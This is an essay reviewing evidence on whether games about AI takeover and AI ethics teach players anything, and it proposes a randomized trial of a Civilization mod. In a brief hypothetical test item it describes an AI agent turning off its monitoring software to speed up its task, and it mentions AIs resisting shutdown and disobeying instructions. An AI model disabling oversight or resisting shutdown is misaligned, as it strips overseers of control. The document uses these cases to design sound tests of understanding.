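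A team in Amsterdam asked its players more precise questions. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Age of Intelligence* reports that thirty people played a megagame, a role-playing game for many teams, on 3 December 2024. The teams represented countries and technology companies, while an activist and a journalist put pressure on them. In one round, a cyberattack grounded all air traffic, so teams couldn't send representatives across the room. The game was about the ethics of AI, including privacy and fairness, not AI takeover.

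In *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education*, Palha, Bouwer and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 28 of the thirty players. Eleven said they had learned something about AI and ethics, ten a little, and seven nothing. Nobody said they had learned a lot, although one player "had a blast" and found the game very immersive.

The questionnaire also listed ten things that players might now be able to do, and let them answer that they already had the knowledge. Sixteen of the 28 players already knew of an ethical issue to do with privacy or data, and ten of the other 12 said they could now describe one. Of the 16 who hadn't known of a fairness issue, only six said they could now describe one. Nine players could already explain and justify ways of reducing AI's ethical risks, and only six of the other 19 said they could after the game. A single question about whether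 players had learned anything would not have shown these differences.

These results depend on players judging themselves correctly. The 28 respondents answered only after the game, so there were no earlier answers to compare, and some had helped to run the game instead of playing on a team. Nineteen added details, such as the influence of the press or the difficulty of combining ethics with production. Sixteen doubted that they would use a megagame in their own teaching or work, largely because of the time and organisation it requires.

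### What the facilitators of Intelligence Rising recorded

Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their study of 43 games largely on the three facilitators' memories. They also had 17 optional forms that facilitators had filled in after games, and their own reports to clients, written after about a quarter of the games. On the form, the facilitator could describe the group, any changes to the rules, and the main events, and rate how prominent eleven themes had been, such as espionage and military threats.

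Alexander Saeri, who hadn't facilitated any of the games, gave each of the three a document with the forms for their own games. Each then separately listed answers to three questions:

- What do decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years?
- Which storylines, strategies and behaviors kept recurring?
- How had running the games changed the facilitators' own views?

They put their answers on virtual sticky notes, sorted them into groups together, and discussed what to call each group.

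This is a sensible way to pool three people's memories. Making separate lists first lets each person contribute before hearing the others, although the three had been exchanging lessons for years. But they were judging a game they had designed themselves, and their forms recorded what happened in the game, not what players understood about AI before and after it.

The paper's one claim about learning is that players usually arrive fairly confident about how AI will develop and come to appreciate how uncertain the future is. A survey could test this by asking players, before and after the game, for the earliest and latest dates they expect a given advance in AI. If the facilitators are right, the ranges should get wider. The makers also told Axios that they find in-person games more instructive than online ones, but they base this on watching players, not testing them.

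The paper reports more about how the facilitators changed than about how the players did. The facilitators became much more worried that a race could lead to war, and more aware of how hard it is to write an agreement that rivals will keep. They attribute these changes to the games, but the games took place between 2020 and 2024, when ChatGPT appeared and AI became a major political subject. People who worked on AI policy throughout those years might have changed their minds without running any games.

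The players were also very different from the general public. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. In 15 others, more than half were training for such work, and in another 14, at least a couple of players were working or training in these fields. At least 39 of the 43 games therefore included people with expert knowledge. The five conference games all took place at effective altruism events. Existing groups arranged the other 38 games for their members. These groups included seven university courses, seven think tanks or non-profits, four AI companies and two insurers. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth.

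Expert players make more realistic decisions, which is useful for exploring how an AI race might go. But their results are a poor guide to what the game would teach beginners. Experts may already know the takeover argument, which would make the game look less effective than it is. Or they may easily follow a four-hour negotiation that would confuse a beginner, which would make it look more effective. Finding out how much beginners learn would require testing the game with them.

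Better evidence should exist. According to CSER, the project surveys participants before and after play, observes them during it, and has used the results in papers that were due to be published soon afterwards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also announced a separate paper on how the game affects its participants, but it doesn't appear to have been published.

### Before and after two games about bias

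Some researchers have published before-and-after results for games about a different problem, the social biases of generative AI. *Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI* (Solyst, Nakigozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 16 girls aged 13 to 18 at a five-day summer workshop.

The girls played two games with an image generator. In Diversity Duel, two pairs compete to produce the more diverse picture of a subject such as construction workers. Their prompts can have at most six words in the first round, five in the second and four in the third. In Secret Agent, four players write a prompt together, two words at a time, while one of them secretly tries to make the picture less diverse.

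Before the girls played Diversity Duel, the researchers showed them AI-generated pictures of doctors and nurses that followed gender stereotypes, and ten of the 16 called the images good. After the game, five said the same of a set showing executives and executive assistants. The number who said the images weren't good rose from one to seven. The girls may have become better at noticing stereotypes, but the change in pictures could also explain the difference. The researchers could have controlled for this by showing half the girls the executives first.

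With Secret Agent, the number of girls who disagreed with the statement "Bias in AI is not harmful" rose from seven to thirteen. The workshop leaders gave a lesson on stereotypes and biased algorithms before that game. If the girls answered the first questionnaire before the lesson, the results combine the effects of the lesson and the game.

The statement is also a poor test of what Secret Agent was meant to teach, which was that AI needs some bias to work and that only some bias is harmful. A girl who had learned this and a girl who now thought all bias was harmful could both disagree with the statement. The discussions show the difference better. One girl said that bias about which gender does a job is very harmful, but that bias about which color of shoes suits a style doesn't matter. A survey on AI takeover would have the same weakness if it asked only whether players were more worried,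 because someone who now feared a robot uprising would get the same score as someone who could explain instrumental goals.

The researchers also judged the girls' written reasons. After Diversity Duel, eight girls showed better understanding, six showed no change and two got worse. Those who improved were 16.9 years old on average, and those who didn't change were 13.3. After Secret Agent, the girls who improved were younger (14.0 on average) than those who didn't change (15.9), perhaps because the older girls had given good answers before they played. With 16 girls and no comparison group, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they are a reason to report results separately for beginners and for people who already know the subject.

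*"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) describes a similar test of a party game with 30 adults, mostly groups of friends. They played in threes for six seven-minute rounds and answered surveys before and after. The researchers tracked whether each player's understanding of generative AI was accurate, flawed or missing. This scoring would suit a game about AI takeover because it can identify players who started with no idea why AI might be dangerous and finished with a wrong one.

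### Three minutes of reading

Reading is a useful comparison for games because it takes little time. In a pilot study described on the Effective Altruism Forum, Noah Wilson recruited 100 people in the United States, 80 through the paid survey site Prolific and the rest from his friends and family. Each spent about three minutes on average reading one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. One text reported experts' worries, one explained instrumental goals and AI that follows instructions too literally, one used an analogy for superintelligence, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control.

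Wilson then asked the 100 readers how the text had affected their concern about these risks and their support for federal regulation of AI. Seventy-nine reported more concern, including 21 who were "much more concerned", and about 80 reported more support for regulation.

A four-hour game takes as long as 80 of these readings. Wilson spent $125.71 on the Prolific participants, or about $1.57 each, whereas Intelligence Rising usually needs a facilitator for every 8 to 12 players. If designers only want people to say they are more worried, they would do better to hand out a page of text. A game that lasts hours has to offer something more, such as a better understanding of the argument or practice in making decisions. A game people play for fun may also reach people who would never have read the page.

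Wilson's 79% could be much too high, though. He asked about concern only once, after the reading, so people had to estimate how much their opinion had changed. Someone who has just read a page of warnings can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. His friends and family could guess even more easily, since he thanks them for putting up with months of conversation about AI risk. Nobody read a text on an unrelated subject, so there is no way to tell how many people would have reported more concern anyway. He also didn't test whether readers had understood the text.

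Wilson reports effect sizes as Cohen's f, which measures how much the results for the four texts differed from each other. The values were 0.228 for concern and 0.176 for regulation. Wilson takes them as evidence that the reading changed people's opinions, but Cohen's f would have been zero if all four texts had changed opinions equally. The differences between the texts weren't statistically significant (p = 0.179 for concern and p = 0.400 for regulation). The story about losing control raised reported concern the most, with an average score of 1.88, and the explanation of instrumental goals raised it the least, with 1.24, though that may be chance. If a larger study found the same, the explanation of instrumental goals, which is the text closest to the takeover argument, would be the least persuasive of the four.

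### Controlled trials and later tests

Recent preprints do not seem to include a controlled trial of a game about AI takeover. Such a trial would randomly assign people to play the game, read a page about AI takeover, or do something unrelated, and would then test all three groups.

The AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han comes closest to measuring what a game teaches about AI risk. The researchers recruited people online and varied only the maximum risk of a setback in the race. They measured how often players chose unsafe development, but not what players believed about AI. A player could copy an opponent's unsafe move without learning anything about AI in the real world.

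Designers could use the same method to study learning. They could give one group a game with a visible risk counter and another group the same game with a hidden limit, then ask both groups how well anyone can predict a real AI catastrophe. If the first group thought a catastrophe was easier to predict, that would support the complaint that the mod's visible limit misleads players.

A trial of a role-play exercise would take a lot of work. Suppose a game led 90% of players to report more concern, compared with Wilson's 79% for reading. Researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. With ten players per session, that means 17 sessions, and probably more, because people who play together hear the same arguments from the same facilitator, so they tend to give similar answers. Intelligence Rising's facilitators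 ran 43 sessions in nearly four years. A short video game would be much easier to test, since people could play it separately at home.

None of the figures from these studies comes from retesting people weeks or months later. This is a serious gap for games in particular, because their main advantage over reading could be that people remember them longer. Someone may forget a page of text within a week but remember for years a game in which an ally secretly broke a treaty. Researchers could check this by asking players and readers, a few months later, to explain why AI might escape human control.

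## What studies of other games show about learning and attitudes

Researchers have tested games about health, climate change, fake news and school subjects much more thoroughly than games about AI. Some studies compared players with people who had learned the same thing another way, and a few tested both groups again weeks later. These studies give a rough idea of how much a game about AI takeover might teach and which mistakes to avoid when measuring it.

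### How much games teach

Different studies use different tests, so researchers convert the results into a common unit called an effect size. They subtract the comparison group's average score from the players' average and divide the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. For example, if the comparison group averages 60 with a standard deviation of 15, an effect size of 0.3 means that the players average 64.5 and that a typical player scores higher than about 62% of the comparison group. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 or 0.3 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

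*A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues, 2013) pooled the effect sizes from 39 studies with 5,547 participants. The studies compared serious games, which are made mainly to teach, train or persuade, with ordinary teaching such as lectures, reading and exercises. In the table, a positive number favours the games. The range shows the values that fit the data reasonably well, so if it includes zero, the games may have had no advantage.

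| What the studies measured | Effect size | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, all studies | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| Learning, one session of play | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.26 |
| Learning, several sessions | 0.54 | 0.35 to 0.72 |
| Learning, game alone | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Learning, game with other teaching | 0.41 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| Learning, people assigned at random | 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.29 |
| Learning, people not assigned at random | 0.44 | 0.29 to 0.60 |
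| Retention on a later test | 0.36 | 0.07 to 0.68 |
| Motivation | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.56 |

The games taught slightly more than ordinary teaching, but they weren't reliably more motivating. This weakens the case for using a game because people will enjoy it. But students in a class usually can't choose the game or decide when to stop, so the result may not apply to people who play at home.

The effect was only 0.08 in studies that assigned people at random, which should worry designers more than any other result. Without random assignment, a keen teacher may volunteer a good class to play while a weaker class gets the textbook. Games also had almost no advantage over lectures and reading (0.06), but nearly all of those comparisons involved a single session, so the short playing time could explain the result.

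The results for retention are more encouraging. In nine comparisons, people played once and took a test right after playing and again later. The games' advantage grew from 0.14 on the first test to 0.40 on the later one, as one would expect if players forget less than readers do. But most of the later tests took place within five weeks, and the results come from only about 500 people.

Later meta-analyses also favour games. *Digital Games, Design, and Learning* (Clark, Tanner-Smith and Killingsworth, 2016) found an effect size of 0.33 across 57 studies of school and college students. It also found that students learned more from several sessions than from one. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Can Typical Educational Games Support Learning Within Curriculum?* argues that how a game is designed matters as much as whether a game is used, just as nobody would claim that all books are good for learning.

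Effects vary widely around the average. *Digital Learning Games for Mathematics and Computer Science Education* reports effect sizes for mathematics learning from 0.13 to more than 2, and calls for more preregistered randomized trials.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Digital Serious Games on Knowledge and Attitudes in Public Health*, reviewed 40 randomized trials of health games with 8,764 participants. The pooled effect was 0.66 for knowledge and 0.50 for attitudes, which included beliefs and intentions. Several sessions again had larger effects than one, for knowledge (0.76 versus 0.43) and attitudes (0.53 versus 0.30).

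These effects look far better than 0.08, but the games were often compared with weaker alternatives. In 17 of the 40 trials, the comparison group received no teaching, so a game that did better there might still teach less than a leaflet. One trial in Singapore compared a vaccination game with an ordinary website in 374 adults. Knowledge and attitudes improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

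Huang and colleagues also estimated the range of effects a new study might plausibly find, which was −0.97 to 2.29 for knowledge and −0.42 to 1.43 for attitudes. Someone designing a new game therefore can't assume it will do better than the alternative just because health games do so on average.

*A meta-analysis with examination of moderators* (2018) covers 46 studies of educational games and simulations, and reports an effect of 0.67 on thinking and 0.51 on feelings, but only 0.04 on behaviour. A game intended to recruit people into AI safety would need a much larger effect on behaviour.

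### Negotiating about the climate

World Climate is probably the well-studied game most similar to the AI role-plays. Participants join one of six delegations to the UN climate talks, such as China's or the European Union's. The delegations negotiate face to face, and each pledges a path for its emissions up to 2100. The facilitator enters the pledges into a computer model called C-ROADS, which calculates the resulting warming in about a second.

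In the organisers' experience, the participants' first pledges always fall short of the goal and often lead to about 3.3°C of warming. The participants ask why, and after the facilitator explains, they negotiate again. The session ends with a debrief.

Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed people before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. The sessions lasted from one and a half to three hours. Of the 2,042 participants, 42% completed enough of both surveys to be included in the analysis.

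| What the survey measured | Average before, out of 100 | Average after | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that people cause climate change | 74 | 85 | 0.27 |
| Knowing its likely impacts | 89 | 92 | 0.35 |
| Understanding how carbon dioxide accumulates | 33 | 50 | 0.35 |
| Feeling that the problem is urgent | 74 | 79 | 0.38 |
| Feeling hopeful | 61 | 65 | 0.20 |
| Intending to act | 81 | 85 | 0.28 |

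The gain most relevant to games about AI is players' better understanding of accumulation. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air as long as emissions exceed removals, just as a bathtub keeps filling while the tap runs faster than the drain. Many people wrongly think it will stop rising once emissions stop rising. A player of CSER's mod can make the same mistake by expecting a new safety lab to lower the risk counter, when it only slows the counter's rise. The World Climate results suggest that people can learn this kind of rule by watching their own plan fail.

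The survey had no comparison group, so its effect sizes measure change from before to after and can't be compared directly with those from controlled trials. Some of the change might have happened without the game. Scores rose from 59 to 69 among people who initially felt the least urgency, and went from 88 to 87 among those who felt the most. The researchers attribute this to a ceiling, since someone near the top of a scale has little room to rise. But people who give unusually low answers also tend to give more typical ones the next time, whatever they do in between.

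Nobody surveyed the participants months later or checked whether they acted on their intentions. Several of the researchers also worked for Climate Interactive, the organisation behind the game, and some ran sessions themselves.

People whose sense of urgency or hope grew more also tended to report a bigger increase in their intention to act, but gains in knowledge were not linked to that increase. A game about AI could therefore make people want to act without improving their understanding of the danger, and a survey of intentions alone would not show this.

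World Climate also seemed to work for American participants who opposed government regulation of markets. The share of them who knew that people cause climate change rose from 65% to 83%, and they gained at least as much overall as those who favoured regulation. A game about AI might similarly reach people who dislike the idea of regulating it, provided it lets them choose their own policies, as World Climate does.

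### Better judgment or more distrust

In Bad News, a free online game about misinformation, players take the role of someone who spreads fake news and learn six common tricks for doing it. Its makers compare the game to a vaccine. They hope a weak dose of manipulation will help people resist the real thing.

Early results looked good. Scimex's *Could an online game help to discern fake news from real?* reports that 15 minutes of play made people more resistant to viral misinformation. *Good News about Bad News*, a study by people involved with the game, found that playing also made people more confident in their judgments.

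But a person can catch more fake headlines simply by distrusting every headline. In this invented example, someone judges ten fake headlines and ten true ones.

| | Fake headlines called fake | True headlines called fake | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| After, with more distrust | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| After, with better judgment | 8 | 2 | 16 |

A test that used only fake headlines would give the last two rows the same score. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford explains that researchers separate discrimination, the ability to tell good from bad, from bias, the tendency to favour one answer. A radar operator who reports every blip, for example, can spot every plane through bias alone.

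*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed earlier experiments on Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. In most of them, people rated true and fake news before and after playing, while a control group played an irrelevant game. The reanalysis compared how often people caught fake items with how often they rejected true ones, across different levels of strictness.

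When the true and fake items were comparable, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found no improvement in players' ability to tell them apart. Players had only become more likely to call any item false. This can do harm, because most news that people see may be true. If 5 of every 100 headlines are fake, the distrustful player in the table catches one more fake headline but rejects 19 more true ones. If the game has also made the player more confident, these mistakes may be harder to correct.

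*Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* notes that researchers still disagree about whether these games improve judgment or spread general skepticism. If they do spread skepticism, the problem may be fixable. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that players became better at telling true from false when the researchers added exercises with feedback.

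Measuring concern about AI raises the same problem, because a higher score could mean better understanding or just more alarm.

A better test would use pairs of cases:

- An AI agent turns off its monitoring software because the monitoring slows down its task.
- A chatbot writes a sad poem about wanting to be free after a user asks for one.

Someone who understands instrumental goals should see that the agent is more relevant to the takeover argument than the poet. Someone who is merely alarmed will worry about both, or perhaps more about the poet because the poem sounds more human. Skeptics can also pass this test, because they can recognise which case is relevant to the argument without thinking a takeover is likely.

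### Civilization in the classroom

The education researcher Kurt Squire had students play Civilization III, an earlier game in the series that CSER chose for its mod. He watched them play in school and after school, and interviewed them about what they were learning. He described the work in his doctoral thesis, *Replaying History* (2004), and in an article, *Changing the Game* (2005).

About a quarter of the students who played Civilization in school found it too hard, complicated or dull, and left to join reading groups. Another quarter loved it, including many who did badly in ordinary lessons. Students often learned by failing, because losing a city gave them a reason to ask how geography, trade and technology affected one another.

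Squire's study shows that some students can learn to reason about history with a commercial strategy game, but Squire didn't set out to measure how much more they learned than a comparison class. Another study, by Squire and others, has one of the largest effects in Wouters and colleagues' tables, 1.75, but it tested a game about electromagnetism.

A study that tests only the students who finish a game can overstate how much a whole class would learn from it. Suppose 100 students start a game. Of these, 25 quit and gain nothing, 50 gain 5 points each on a test, and 25 gain 15 points each. The average gain is 8.3 points among those who finish, but 6.25 among everyone who started. A teacher choosing an activity for a whole class needs the lower figure.

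People who download a mod about superintelligence already like Civilization and find something appealing in the subject. Their enthusiasm could make the mod look better than it would with other people. But some of them, like the expert players of Intelligence Rising, may already know the takeover argument and have less to learn.

In the study by Rooney-Varga and colleagues, 44% of participants had to attend World Climate as part of a course or programme unrelated to climate change. They gained about as much as the volunteers. This suggests that a facilitated session of up to three hours can work for people who didn't choose to attend, but it is weaker evidence about a complicated video game that people play alone and can quit whenever they like.

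People who complete surveys can also differ from those who don't. People who completed both World Climate surveys already had more education, knew more about the impacts of climate change and had stronger intentions to act before the session than those who completed only the first. The gains were similar in sessions with high and low response rates, but this doesn't show how people who never answered would have responded.

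### What discussion after play contributes

Players can get good at a game without being able to explain what they have learned. Wouters and colleagues call this intuitive knowledge and suggest that putting it into words helps people connect it with what they already know. In a debrief, the facilitator can ask players to explain their choices and say which parts of the game resemble the real world.

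The evidence for debriefing after serious games is mostly indirect. In the table, games combined with other teaching had about twice the effect of games alone, but the other teaching included exercises and lessons as well as discussion. Wouters and colleagues also tested only for a difference in the direction they had predicted, which gave a p-value of 0.048. The usual test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would give about 0.10, which isn't statistically significant.

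In research on training, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples of teams and individuals who had discussed their performance after a task. On average, these debriefs improved later performance, with an effect size of 0.67. But the participants were mostly trying to do better at the same sort of task the next time. Players of a game about AI takeover don't go on to face a real one, so designers can infer little from this result about whether a debrief would improve players' judgment of the risk.

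The World Climate study can't show what the debrief contributes either, because every session ended with one. The *Serious Games Cookbook*, a 2024 guide to climate games by Whitby, Mao and colleagues, advises facilitators to plan what happens before and after play, because the introduction shapes players' expectations and later reflection can turn the experience into practical next steps. This is sensible advice from practitioners, but the guide doesn't measure its effect.

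Players may also score well on a test because of the debrief rather than the game, for example if a facilitator spends 20 minutes explaining instrumental goals afterward. To find out what the game contributed, researchers would have to give another group the same explanation without the game.

### What could carry over to AI takeover

The findings about knowledge are the most likely to apply, because learning what an instrumental goal is isn't very different from learning how carbon dioxide accumulates or how a vaccine works. In both the educational and the health reviews, players learned more from several sessions than from one. This favours the mod and Universal Paperclips, which people can return to, over a role-play that is run only once.

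Expensive graphics may not be necessary. In Wouters and colleagues' analysis, games with simple text or diagrams had a larger effect on learning (0.46) than cartoon-like games (0.20) or realistic ones (0.14). Universal Paperclips would belong in the first group. But the three groups also differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that plain graphics cause better learning.

Findings about attitudes are harder to transfer to games about superintelligent AI. When World Climate makes people more worried, we can use climate evidence from outside the game to judge whether the worry is justified. C-ROADS, the climate model used in the game, closely reproduces measurements going back to 1850, and participants can change its assumptions to see how much they matter. Researchers can compare a health game's advice with medical trials, and with Bad News, they know which headlines are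 false.

No AI takeover has happened, so players and researchers have no past case against which to check a game's rules. AI systems have disobeyed instructions, but there is no record of how often such behaviour leads to a takeover, or of how much a unit of safety research reduces the chance of one. Climate scientists could point to the error if C-ROADS exaggerated warming, but no measurement can show whether the mod's limit should be 8,000 instead of 800, or whether it should exist at all.

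A rise in concern therefore does not by itself show that players learned anything. A game with badly exaggerated rules would probably raise concern at least as much as an accurate one. Researchers can still measure learning by testing whether players understand the argument, know the main objections to it, and can tell which events are relevant to it.

### A trial of the Civilization mod

A trial of CSER's mod could assign adults at random to one of three groups:

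- One group plays the mod, starting in the modern era, for several sessions over two weeks.
- One group plays Civilization V without the mod, from the same era and for the same number of hours.
- One group reads a short text containing the arguments from the mod's encyclopedia entries.

Comparing the mod with ordinary Civilization would show what its AI rules and entries add, and comparing it with the text would show whether hours of play work any better than a few minutes of reading. The researchers should recruit people who are willing to play a strategy game, without mentioning AI in the advertisement, and should include everyone they assign in the results, even those who quit.

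Everyone would take the same three tests immediately after the two weeks and again three months later. In the knowledge test, people would explain why an AI with a harmless goal might resist being switched off, and give a serious objection to the takeover argument. Graders wouldn't know which group had written each answer. In the second test, people would say how concerned they were about AI takeover and other AI risks. The judgment test would use pairs of cases like the agent and the poet, and people would also say whether anyone can predict exactly when a catastrophe would occur.

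If the mod raised concern without improving judgment, it would have the same problem as Bad News. If players and readers did equally well at first but players remembered more after three months, the extra hours of play might be worthwhile. If readers did just as well both times, CSER could reach more people with the text.

The trial needs enough people to distinguish a real difference from chance. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is:

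people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect size)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, known as 80% power. For an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, close to the averages for learning in the two older meta-analyses, the calculation is 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.09 = 174.2, so the researchers would need about 175 people in each group.

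The answer depends heavily on which earlier result they expect to repeat.

| Expected effect | Where it comes from | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Attitudes in Huang and colleagues' health trials | 63 |
| 0.30 | Roughly the average in the two older meta-analyses | 175 |
| 0.10 | One session of play, in Wouters and colleagues | About 1,570 |
| 0.08 | Randomized studies, in Wouters and colleagues | About 2,450 |

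Some people will drop out before the three-month test. If 30% do, each of the three groups must start with 250 people to finish with 175, for a total of 750. The researchers should also choose one main test in advance, since they could otherwise try several and report whichever favoured the mod. They would still be comparing the mod with both the ordinary game and the text, and splitting the 5% significance level between those two comparisons would raise the number needed at the end to about 210 per group.

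A test before play would make the results more precise, because the researchers could account for what each person already knew. But it might also alert people to the subject and change how they play. Rooney-Varga and colleagues, who faced the same problem, suggest giving the survey before play to only some participants, chosen at random.

A trial of this size could still miss a small benefit. If the mod's true effect were 0.1, a comparison with 175 people in each group would detect it only about 15% of the time, so a non-significant result wouldn't show that the mod teaches nothing.
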